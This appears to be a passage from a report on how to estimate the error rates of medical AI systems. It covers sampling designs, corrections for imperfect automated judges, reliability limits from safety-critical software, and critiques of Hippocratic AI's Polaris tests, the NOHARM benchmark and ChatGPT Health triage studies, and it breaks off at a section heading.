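Reviewers checking a random sample mostly see correct decisions, which explains the appeal of a risk-ordered queue like Anterior's. But reviewing only the doubtful cases cannot establish the system's overall error rate.

Suppose an automated judge flags 5,000 of a medical AI's 100,000 decisions as doubtful. Clinicians review a random sample of 1,000 flagged decisions and find errors in 200. This 20% error rate far overstates the rate across all 100,000 decisions, because the sample includes only decisions that looked doubtful. It is also a poor measure of progress. If engineers improved the judge to raise fewer false alarms, the error rate among flagged decisions would rise even though the medical AI had not changed.

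The remedy is to review some unflagged cases too. For a stratified estimate, reviewers divide the decisions into groups, or strata, check a random sample from each, and scale each result up to the size of its group.

| | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 95,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 190 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 202 | 1,190 |

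The estimated error rate is 1.19%. Simply dividing the 202 errors by the 2,000 reviews would give 10.1%, more than eight times too high.

Nearly all the uncertainty about the number of errors comes from the unflagged group, where clinicians found two errors in a sample of 1,000 decisions. That result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 0.024% to 0.72%, or about 23 to 685 errors across all 95,000 unflagged decisions. The range for the flagged group is much narrower, from roughly 880 to 1,130 errors. Even if clinicians had found no errors in the unflagged sample, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be 285.

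Stratification lets clinicians review fewer decisions for the same precision. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is about 150 errors for this design. A plain random sample of 2,000 would have a standard error of about 240, and would have to grow to about 5,300 to match the stratified one. The gain depends on how the reviews are split between the groups. Reviewing each group in proportion to its size (100 flagged and 1,900 unflagged) would give a standard error of about 220, only slightly better than no stratification. The best split is roughly 640 flagged and 1,360 unflagged, but calculating it requires already knowing the error rates.

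A programme can also vary the chance of review case by case. Importance sampling gives suspicious cases a higher chance of selection and weights each reviewed case in inverse proportion to that chance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined this with stratification and tested the combination on six datasets. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, it was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the suspicion scores were poor, but adding strata corrected this. The combination was not always the best method, and the tests used conventional classifiers on cases whose correct answers were already available. Importance sampling also requires every case that might contain an error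 to have some chance of selection, and cases at the bottom of a risk-ordered queue may have none.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They had a language model score every decision that several AI systems made as 300 patients' cases unfolded. For a stratified random sample of complete cases, three clinicians independently scored each decision, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The researchers then used sampling weights to estimate rates for the whole set from the clinicians' scores. Among the runs on one hospital's records that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. Reviewing only final diagnoses would have missed those decisions, however large the sample.

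### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If an automated judge scores every decision, it is tempting to report the share it flags as the error rate. That share mixes real errors with false alarms. Let p be the true error rate, q the share flagged, Se the judge's sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) and Sp its specificity (the share of correct decisions it passes). Then:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

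The first term is the errors the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With q = 5%, Se = 80% and Sp = 96%, p is 0.01/0.76, or about 1.3%. Of 5,000 flags in 100,000 decisions, about 1,050 are real errors and 3,950 are false alarms. If the specificity is 95% instead, p is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. If the specificity is 97%, p is about 2.6%.

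The whole estimate therefore depends on knowing the specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point. Programmes measure it on a calibration set, a group of decisions that both clinicians and the judge have scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry the uncertainty from that set into the final margin of error. In terms of errors, with n decisions scored by the judge alone and a calibration set of m₀ correct decisions and m₁ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

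[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Having the judge score more decisions shrinks only the first term, which in the example is already negligible at n = 100,000. With a calibration set of 1,000 correct decisions and 100 errors, the 95% interval for the true rate still runs from zero to almost 3%. Nearly all of that width comes from the second term, so narrowing the interval requires clinicians to check more correct decisions, which is tedious and easy to neglect.

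An insurer or regulator may only want to know whether the error rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a share of decisions flagged by the judge, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty about the judge. If the limit is 1%, the judge in the example would flag 4.76% of decisions from a system exactly at the limit, and the allowance for a calibration set of the same size lowers the passing mark to about 3.7%. But this judge flags 4% of correct decisions, so even a perfect system would usually fail. Clinicians could certify the same system directly by reviewing 300 random decisions and finding no errors. Feng and colleagues do identify conditions in which the judge helps, and their illustrations use a failure limit of 25%, where false alarms matter much less.

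Better judges reduce this problem but don't remove it. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a judge that catches every error and has a specificity of 99% still raises about ten false alarms for each error it catches.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach measures the judge's average mistake directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many cheap machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. For clinical decisions it works like this:

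1. The judge scores all 100,000 decisions and flags 5.0% of them.
2. Clinicians review a random 2,000 without seeing the judge's verdicts, and find 24 errors, or 1.2%.
3. The judge flagged 100 of those 2,000, or 5.0%, so on this sample it overstated the error rate by 3.8 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this gap the rectifier.
4. Subtracting the gap from the judge's overall figure gives 5.0 − 3.8 = 1.2%.
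5. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance of the gap/2,000 + variance of the judge's verdicts/100,000).

Here the estimate equals the clinicians' own rate, because the judge flagged the same share of the sample as of the whole. The judge's flags change the estimate only when the sample happens to contain too many or too few flagged cases. If the sample had contained 110 flags and still 24 errors, the gap would have been 4.3 points and the estimate 0.7%. That correction is too large, since only one flag in five is a real error and ten extra flags should account for only about two extra errors.

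A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by weighting the judge's verdicts. Here the best weight is about 0.2, which would change the estimate from 1.2% to 1.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the unweighted version is more precise than the sensitivity-and-specificity correction in large samples. It also proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the best-weighted version is as precise as any method can be with the same random sample. The formulas give these approximate standard errors for the total of 1,190 errors in the flagging example.

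| Use of 2,000 clinician reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, sensitivity-and-specificity correction | 570 |
| Random sample, unweighted prediction-powered inference | 450 |
| Random sample, judge ignored | 240 |
| Random sample, PPI++ with the best weight | 220 |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged cases | 150 |

When errors are rare and the judge raises many false alarms, the judge is much more useful for choosing which cases clinicians should read than for adjusting the result afterwards. If the judge raised only one false alarm per 1,000 correct decisions, the standard error of the unweighted method would fall to about 125, well below the standard error from ignoring the judge.

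Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer when the calibration cases differ from live ones. Lee and colleagues favour the older formula because it still works if the calibration set contains an unusual proportion of errors, which can bias prediction-powered inference. But the formula assumes that the judge is equally sensitive and specific on both sets. A stored set of difficult cases probably violates this assumption, because a judge is likely to make more mistakes on them. A fresh random sample of live decisions avoids the problem and allows the use of prediction-powered inference, which is more precise.

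Reusing an old calibration set to compare two systems is particularly risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's accuracy by J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one model's calibration for both on these questions ranked the two models in the wrong order with high statistical confidence. The models were small and the judges were not the strongest available in 2026, but a company that updates its system and keeps the old calibration runs the same kind of risk.

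A correction can also overshoot. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer put the difference between two sets of responses at 11.3 percentage points. The correction lowered the estimate to 3.2, well below the 7.0 given by the reference rater, which was itself a language model.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these formulas treat the reviewed cases as independent. But decisions come in clusters that share a guideline, a hospital or a badly scanned form, and software tends to repeat a mistake throughout a cluster. Suppose 1,000 reviews come from 50 hospitals, 20 from each, and the correlation between errors within a hospital is 0.05. The variance of the estimated error rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what it would be if the cases were independent, so the 1,000 reviews give only about as much precision as 510 independent ones.

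Analysts can allow for clustering by resampling whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, and calculated the margin of error by resampling papers instead of individual pairs of points. The calculation still assumed that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that allows the judge's accuracy to vary between groups.

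The system also has to stay the same while reviewers collect the sample. If the vendor changes the model halfway through those 60 days, the 30,000 cases will come from two different systems. Even a fix for a known fault makes the earlier reviews weaker evidence about the current system, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Engineers can rerun stored cases to look for such faults, but measuring the new version's error rate in live use requires new reviews.

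A change in the mix of cases can matter just as much. Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of complex ones. If complex requests rise from 2% to 10% of the total, the overall error rate triples from 0.2% to 0.6%, even though the system is no worse at either type. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a method for certifying, with 95% confidence, a group of cases that an AI agent may settle without review. According to the paper, hospitals cannot simply borrow one another's thresholds and must keep measuring errors in the accepted group after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after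 release.

Finally, these estimates assume that reviewers judge each case correctly. If clinicians miss half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 30,000 clean reviews is 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. False alarms, where reviewers reject correct decisions, distort low rates even more. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% will appear to have a rate of about 1.1% if its reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct decisions. A second opinion on every apparent error would remove many false alarms with little extra work, since there are few cases to recheck. Finding missed errors takes much more work because they could be anywhere among the cases that passed.

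### Very low failure rates

Engineers working on software for aircraft and nuclear plants met the limits of testing long before clinical AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. To see one failure, testers would on average have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies at once for about 114 years.

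Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating what a failure-free record implies about future failures. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance of surviving a further period t after a failure-free period t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has only a 50:50 chance of going as long again without a failure. If we count decisions instead of hours, 30,000 flawless decisions give a 23% chance that the next 100,000 will also be flawless. An observer who started with a strong belief that the system is reliable could be more confident, but that belief would need its own evidence.

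Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and the rest are harder to find. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, raising the average time to failure 3.7-fold took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

Adding a second AI to check the first could lower the error rate, but how much depends on whether the two fail independently. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases and the checker misses one error in 1,000, independent failures would give a combined rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli examined this approach for aircraft software, where separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer takes a vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.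 One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Language models that learned from much of the same text may well have even more weaknesses in common. Reviewers could test the combination directly, but they would need about 3 million reviews with no errors to rule out an error rate above one in a million. At 100 reviews a day, that would take 30,000 clinician-days.

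Clinical decisions have an advantage over flight control because they can be tested much faster than they arise in use. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that this can make it practical to test a slow system. A system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. An AI system can process millions of stored cases, so computing time is rarely the obstacle. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, which is the expensive part of testing in medicine.

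Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the procedure for deciding which answers are right then became more important. They also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence the claim requires.

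Some other engineers took the original paper as a reason to reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-deception. Others used the impossibility of proving a tiny failure rate to defend certification based on good working practices. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both, because good practices do not guarantee a reliable product and the remaining uncertainty is easiest to debate as a probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes the safety standard IEC 61508 as taking a middle position, because it recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

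Civil aviation's record raises a more practical objection, since systems can evidently be much safer than anyone could prove before using them. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Strigini accepted that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe despite its extreme requirements. He argued that writing out the probabilities is still useful, because it can expose an outlandish claim and identify the evidence that would support a more modest one.

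A modest claim about reliability may be enough in medicine. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993, when discussing robotic surgery, that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk where human work is known to be failure-prone. A few hundred random reviews could show that an AI system makes far fewer wrongful refusals than insurers did in 2019, but they would provide almost no evidence about a fatal error that occurs once in a million decisions. At 100,000 decisions a day, such an error would happen about every ten days.

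## Tests before release: simulated patient calls and fixed clinical cases

Before releasing a medical AI system, its developer can test it on calls with clinicians pretending to be patients, or on written cases for which experts have agreed on the right answers. Hippocratic AI, a California company whose software phones patients, has run simulated calls on a very large scale and now reports wrong advice in about one call in 1,000. Researchers using written cases have found potentially severe errors in up to 22% of them. Much of the difference comes from how the tests were designed, so these rates are a poor guide to which systems are safer.

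### Clinicians who play patients

Hippocratic AI's system, Polaris, calls patients for tasks such as checking in after a hospital stay and coaching before a colonoscopy. One language model talks to the patient while more than thirty others check for particular problems, such as an overdose or an abnormal test result. According to Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, the software does not diagnose or prescribe, and it does not handle mental health disorders, hospice care or children under two. Polaris's error rate is therefore for a narrower and probably easier task than giving open-ended advice, which most other studies test.

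Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe how the company tested it:

1. A nurse or physician talks to the AI while playing a patient, and flags anything that seems unsafe.
2. Specially trained nurses on the company's staff decide whether each flag is justified and grade how much harm the advice could do.
3. Emergency and primary care physicians settle the complex cases.

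They count 306,965 calls by 6,527 clinicians. Bhimani (2025), in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, gives 307,038 calls and 6,234 clinicians for what is evidently the same exercise. The company repeated the test on four successive versions and fixed faults in between, which makes this an evaluation programme rather than ad hoc testing. Correct advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.58% in the last. Advice that could cause minor harm fell to 0.08%. Advice that could cause severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%, and advice that could cause death fell from 0.05% to 0.00%.

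The same paper has a table by version, which adds the newer Polaris 4.0.

| | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
| Wrong but harmless | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Could cause minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
| Could cause severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
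| Could cause death | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The 99.58% figure does not appear in it. Bhimani's account indicates that the last of the four versions was Polaris 3.0. If so, the paper gives two scores for the same system, and the lower score is outside the confidence interval of the higher one (99.53% to 99.63%).

The baseline figures for Polaris 1.0 have also changed. In 2025, Bhimani reported 96.79% correct advice and a severe-harm rate of 0.06%, but the 2026 table gave 93.23% and 0.32%. Between Polaris 1.0 and 2.0, severe errors rose from 0.06% to 0.10% in the 2025 figures but fell by about two-thirds in the 2026 figures. The company may have regraded old calls or added new ones, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which baseline a reader uses.

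### What zero severe errors rules out

The confidence interval gives a rough idea of how many calls the final version had. With 99.58% correct and a margin of 0.05 percentage points either way, the usual formula for a proportion gives

n = 1.96² × 0.9958 × 0.0042 / 0.0005² ≈ 64,000

The published interval is rounded, so it is consistent with any number of calls from about 53,000 to 79,000. With no severe errors in 64,000 calls, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the severe error rate of 3/64,000, or about 1 in 21,000.

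That limit is far tighter than most medical AI studies could establish, but it doesn't support the paper's phrase "complete elimination of severe harm risk". The company says Polaris has made more than 10 million real patient calls. At a rate of 1 in 21,000, about 470 of those would contain potentially severe errors. Three severe errors in 64,000 calls would also round to 0.00%, and the upper limit would then be about 1 in 8,000.

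The calculation treats the calls as independent, although each clinician made 47 of them on average. If a nurse never thinks to mention chest pain, none of that nurse's calls will test how the system responds to it.

### Errors that nobody flags

The limit of 1 in 21,000 also assumes that the actors noticed every severe error. An actor has to judge the advice by ear while playing a part and following a scenario. A wrong dose is fairly easy to catch, but it is much harder to notice when the AI fails to ask a question it should have asked.

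The staff nurses and physicians review only what an actor has flagged. They can dismiss a flag but cannot add an error the actor missed, so their review can only lower the error count. The staff nurses also work for the company that sells the product. To estimate how many errors the actors miss, outside nurses could read the transcripts of a random sample of unflagged calls, or the company could plant known errors in some calls and count how many the actors catch.

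Nurses also make unusually good patients, because they know which symptoms matter and how to pronounce drug names. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves argue that live calls expose failures that curated data misses, because real patients answer indirectly, talk over background noise and switch languages. A common failure is hearing the Spanish "sí" as the letter C, which can make a patient's yes unintelligible. *Built For Trust* asserts that live performance matches the simulated results, but gives no figures for the comparison.

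In the company's first large test, described in *Polaris* (2024), the researchers excluded participants whose initial conversations lasted fewer than twenty turns, or about four minutes. That probably removed people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some whose calls went badly.

### Where the 81% for human clinicians comes from

The last column of the table, which dates from the 2024 test, suggests that human clinicians give wrong advice in nearly one call in five. In that test, the researchers randomly chose 60 of the nurses who were playing patients for the AI and had them also talk to a separate team of human nurses, who received the same patient backgrounds and goals for the call. One of the many questions in a survey the 60 filled in afterwards was whether the advice could have done harm, and the answers exactly match the percentages in the 2026 table.

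So the human score is the opinion of the person playing the patient, and *Polaris* presents it as part of a "subjective evaluation", whereas under the three-tier system an error counts against the AI only if the company's reviewers agree with the flag. A fairer comparison is between the human nurses' 81% and the 97% that nurses gave Polaris 1.0 in the same survey. The gap in the AI's favour is still large, but the raters knew whether they were talking to a machine. They may also have used the survey loosely, since the human nurses scored only 87% on whether they were as effective as a nurse.

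### From simulated calls to live ones

Mukherjee and colleagues say the 99.9% for Polaris 4.0 covers "all connected calls", which suggests live calls with patients. If so, the Polaris 4.0 figures in the table come from a different kind of test than those for earlier versions. Real patients can't be relied on to flag bad advice, so errors have to be found by automated raters, which score every call, or by clinicians who review transcripts and incident reports later. Either method could miss more or fewer errors than a nurse on the line would, so the rise from 99.38% to 99.90% can't be attributed to better software alone.

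Over the same period, the share of connected calls that the system escalated to a human, either immediately or within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The company reports that escalation errors also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%. Fewer escalations would be an improvement if most of the earlier ones were unnecessary, but finding any that were missed requires checking calls in which nothing seemed to happen.

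The company does make such checks on the forms Polaris fills in during calls. Human experts recheck every field in a random 2.5% of live calls, and in late 2025 they corrected between 0.1% and 0.2% of fields. Applying the same method to medical advice would give a much more convincing figure than the 99.9%.

Hippocratic AI's home page in late 2026, *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, lists the same 99.90% score for Polaris 6.0 as for Polaris 4.0, after a total of 775,000 test calls. At that level, the score no longer distinguishes one version from another. The company also claims "zero incidents of harm since inception", but it can only count incidents it learned about.

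### One hundred consultations with rated answers

With fixed cases, every system gets the same questions and outsiders can run the test. NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is the most detailed example. Its 100 consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, were chosen from a pool of 16,399 at Stanford. All the specialists who reviewed a case had to approve it and its recommendations, so the set leaves out cases on which they disagreed. A system might do worse on those cases.

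The researchers built the list of possible answers by asking eight language models for both good and bad recommendations. They merged the 17,278 replies into 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. The three physicians supplied 12,747 ratings of these actions. A tested model loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out an appropriate one.

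The first version of the study covered 31 models, nearly all from 2025. The best made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors, partly because of the list of actions: when a program picked actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions.

More selective models were not safer. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest share of clearly appropriate actions among its non-harmful recommendations, but it recommended every important action in only 28% of cases. A program that only offered reassurance made severe errors in 29% of cases, more than any model.

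Wu and colleagues also gave 30 of the cases to ten internal medicine physicians, who could search the internet but not use AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on the study's safety score, and the physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. Each physician answered only ten cases and could not examine the patient or read the full chart, so the result is better evidence about written advice than about medical practice. Still, it shows that a 9% rate of severe errors is not obviously worse than what patients get now.

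Newer models do better, with rates as low as 2.9% in the 2026 version of the study, but the two versions' rates aren't directly comparable. The rate for a program that does nothing rose from 29% to 37%, even though such a program can't change, so the cases, ratings or scoring must differ between versions.

Companies have begun to advertise their NOHARM results. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), for example, advertises the result for a product of Phull's own company. Wu and colleagues had warned that developers tune their models to whatever benchmarks exist. As developers do this, a good score on 100 fixed cases becomes weaker evidence of how a model will perform on new ones.

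### Reading every sentence of a note

The search for errors was much more thorough in Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-drafted notes than in Hippocratic AI's calls. Two doctors read every sentence of each note and its transcript, so the rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions did not depend on anyone flagging an error first.

The researchers work for Tortus, which makes this kind of software, and they used the test to improve the software. In one comparison, a new prompt cut major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations from four to one. The drop in omissions is probably real, but the drop in hallucinations could easily be chance. The improvement is likely to be smaller with a clinic's own patients, because the researchers kept revising the prompts in response to the errors they found and drew all the transcripts from one small collection of acted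 consultations.

The paper also reports reducing major errors below the rates in notes written by people. It cites an estimate that human notes average at least one error and four omissions. Across all the experiments, the AI's notes averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. If the definitions match, which is doubtful, the AI's notes contained clearly fewer false statements but almost as many omissions.

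### Half of the emergencies, from four vignettes

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service within days of its launch in January 2026. According to the study's log, the service ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025.

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with test results or other measurements and one without. Physicians assigned each of the resulting 60 vignettes to one of four levels:

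- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For half of the vignettes, the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring levels. They then ran every vignette in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and gender, which gave 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health chose too low an urgency level in 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). It also recommended seeing a doctor or going to hospital in 64.8% of responses to cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home.

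The widely reported 51.6% miss rate is based on 64 responses to only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. After a reviewer for the journal questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including those responses would lower the miss rate to 17%. In the published peer review file, the same reviewer noted that the 16 variants had made little difference to the answers, so the study had not really tested the chatbot 960 times.

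According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI welcomed the research but said people use the service differently. OpenAI expects users to add details in response to follow-up questions, whereas the study gave the service one message and told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. The researchers replied that their vignettes were clear and complete, and that ordinary users would write less clearly, so the real miss rate was unlikely to be lower.

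### Retests on 2026 models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested both arguments in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 vignettes on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One run used the original prompt. In others, they rewrote the case in a patient's words and either let the model answer freely or made it reply with one letter. Two language models then converted the free answers into letters.

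This table shows how often the systems sent the patient to the emergency department. Where the two judges disagreed, it gives both counts.

| | ChatGPT Health, all variants | Newer models, original prompt | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
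| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Emergencies missed | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The miss rate for the same patient message was 50% or 21%, depending on the form of the answer. In free answers about ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges scored the main recommendation, same-day care, as level C, which counted as a miss. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers without seeing the judges' scores rated 20 of 23 as safe.

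Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question whether D is the only defensible answer for a patient with asthma who can still speak in full sentences, and their reviewing doctor thought it was not. That objection is persuasive for the version with symptoms alone. It is weaker for the version with measurements, where the patient has low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret as a sign that breathing may soon fail. With the original prompt, every response from the newer models sent that patient to hospital, compared with 3 of 16 from ChatGPT Health. Across the two emergencies with measurements, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 18 of 32 responses, and the newer models missed it in none of 24. The newer models were tested on only one variant of each vignette, but this looks like a failure of the January service and not just an effect of the format.

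The effect of answer format differed between experiments, so neither side's prediction about it holds in general. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they could answer freely. On the original vignettes, free answers did slightly worse overall. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produced a new response, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They also tested the models directly, not ChatGPT Health.

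Better models still miss emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 cases in which a chatbot rated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, so a programme that escalated cases when a model reported low confidence would have caught none of these errors. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings.

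Evidence on the latest models is more limited. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* ranks 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 is first, although the benchmark cannot reliably separate it from the next four. GPT-5.2, which led the first edition, is ninth. But AI systems, including some of the ranked models, wrote the reference answers, and clinicians had not finished checking them. Cortico also set aside some cases that turned out to be harder. Its audit found unsafe answers in 27.0% of those cases, compared with 14.8% of the cases it kept.

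### Why the rates run from 0.1% to over 50%

| Test | Systems | What the rate counts | Who looks for errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 4.0 | 2025 | Connected calls with any wrong advice | Automated raters or later reviewers, apparently | 0.10% |
| Polaris, last version in simulation | About 2025 | Wrong advice in simulated calls | The actor, then company staff | 0.42% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 2023 | Note sentences with a hallucination | Two doctors, reading every sentence | 1.47% |
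| Wu and colleagues, first version | Mostly 2025 | Cases with a potentially severe error | An automated judge, using physicians' ratings | 9% to 22% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | January 2026 | Emergency responses with too low a level | Comparison with a fixed answer | 51.6% |

The systems differ in age and quality, but the methods of counting errors differ more. NOHARM has about 42 possible actions per case, and a model can make an error on any of them. Its best model made 11.8 severe errors across the 100 cases, and its worst made 40.1. Dividing by all 4,249 actions instead of by cases gives rates of 0.28% and 0.94%. The 33 emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed are 51.6% of the responses to clear emergencies in the main test but 3.4% of all 960 responses.

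A telephone service's error rate also depends on its mix of calls. Many connected calls may contain hardly any medical advice. In a pilot that coached patients before a colonoscopy, only 30.8% of 1,627 patients completed full conversations with Polaris. Counting shorter calls in the denominator lowers the error rate without making the advice safer. The error rate among calls in which the patient raised a medical problem would be more useful to a hospital, and it would almost certainly be higher.

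Different definitions widen the gap between the rates further. The survey behind the human comparison asked about harm from advice that the nurse or AI had "provided", which could lead people to think of wrong statements. NOHARM counts omissions as much as wrong statements. If Wu and colleagues had ignored omissions, and omissions made up the average share of every model's severe errors, the best model would have had roughly three severe errors per 100 cases instead of twelve, and the worst nine instead of forty. A looser rule than unanimity among the three physicians would have raised NOHARM's rates.

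The measured rates also depend on the choice of cases. Wu and colleagues picked questions that had puzzled a generalist enough to ask a specialist, and Ramaswamy and colleagues deliberately tested the extremes of urgency. Hippocratic AI's calls are mostly routine and follow a script. Each test's rate applies to its own mix of easy and hard cases, and nobody has shown that this mix matches the cases a particular hospital or chatbot will handle.

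The most useful comparison would put different systems through the same test, but companies would have to take part. Wu and colleagues approached seven that sold medical AI tools with access to reference material, and only two had a suitable connection and agreed. The test would also need to allow conversation while keeping the cases fixed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that each model can ask questions and all get the same answers. Hippocratic AI did something close to this in 2024, when its nurses acted out fixed statements and follow-up instructions on the phone and reviewers checked the transcripts against set criteria. The reviewers read the relevant exchanges whether or not the nurse had noticed a problem, so this smaller test avoided the main weakness of the 307,000 calls.

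## Studies of agreement between clinicians and automated judges

Every error rate depends on someone judging which outputs were wrong, and clinicians who read the same case often disagree. In a large study in Kenya, trained physicians agreed on whether a visit contained an error only a little more often than they would have by chance. Automated judges agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, but that doesn't show that the automated judges were right.

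### Two physicians reading the same visit

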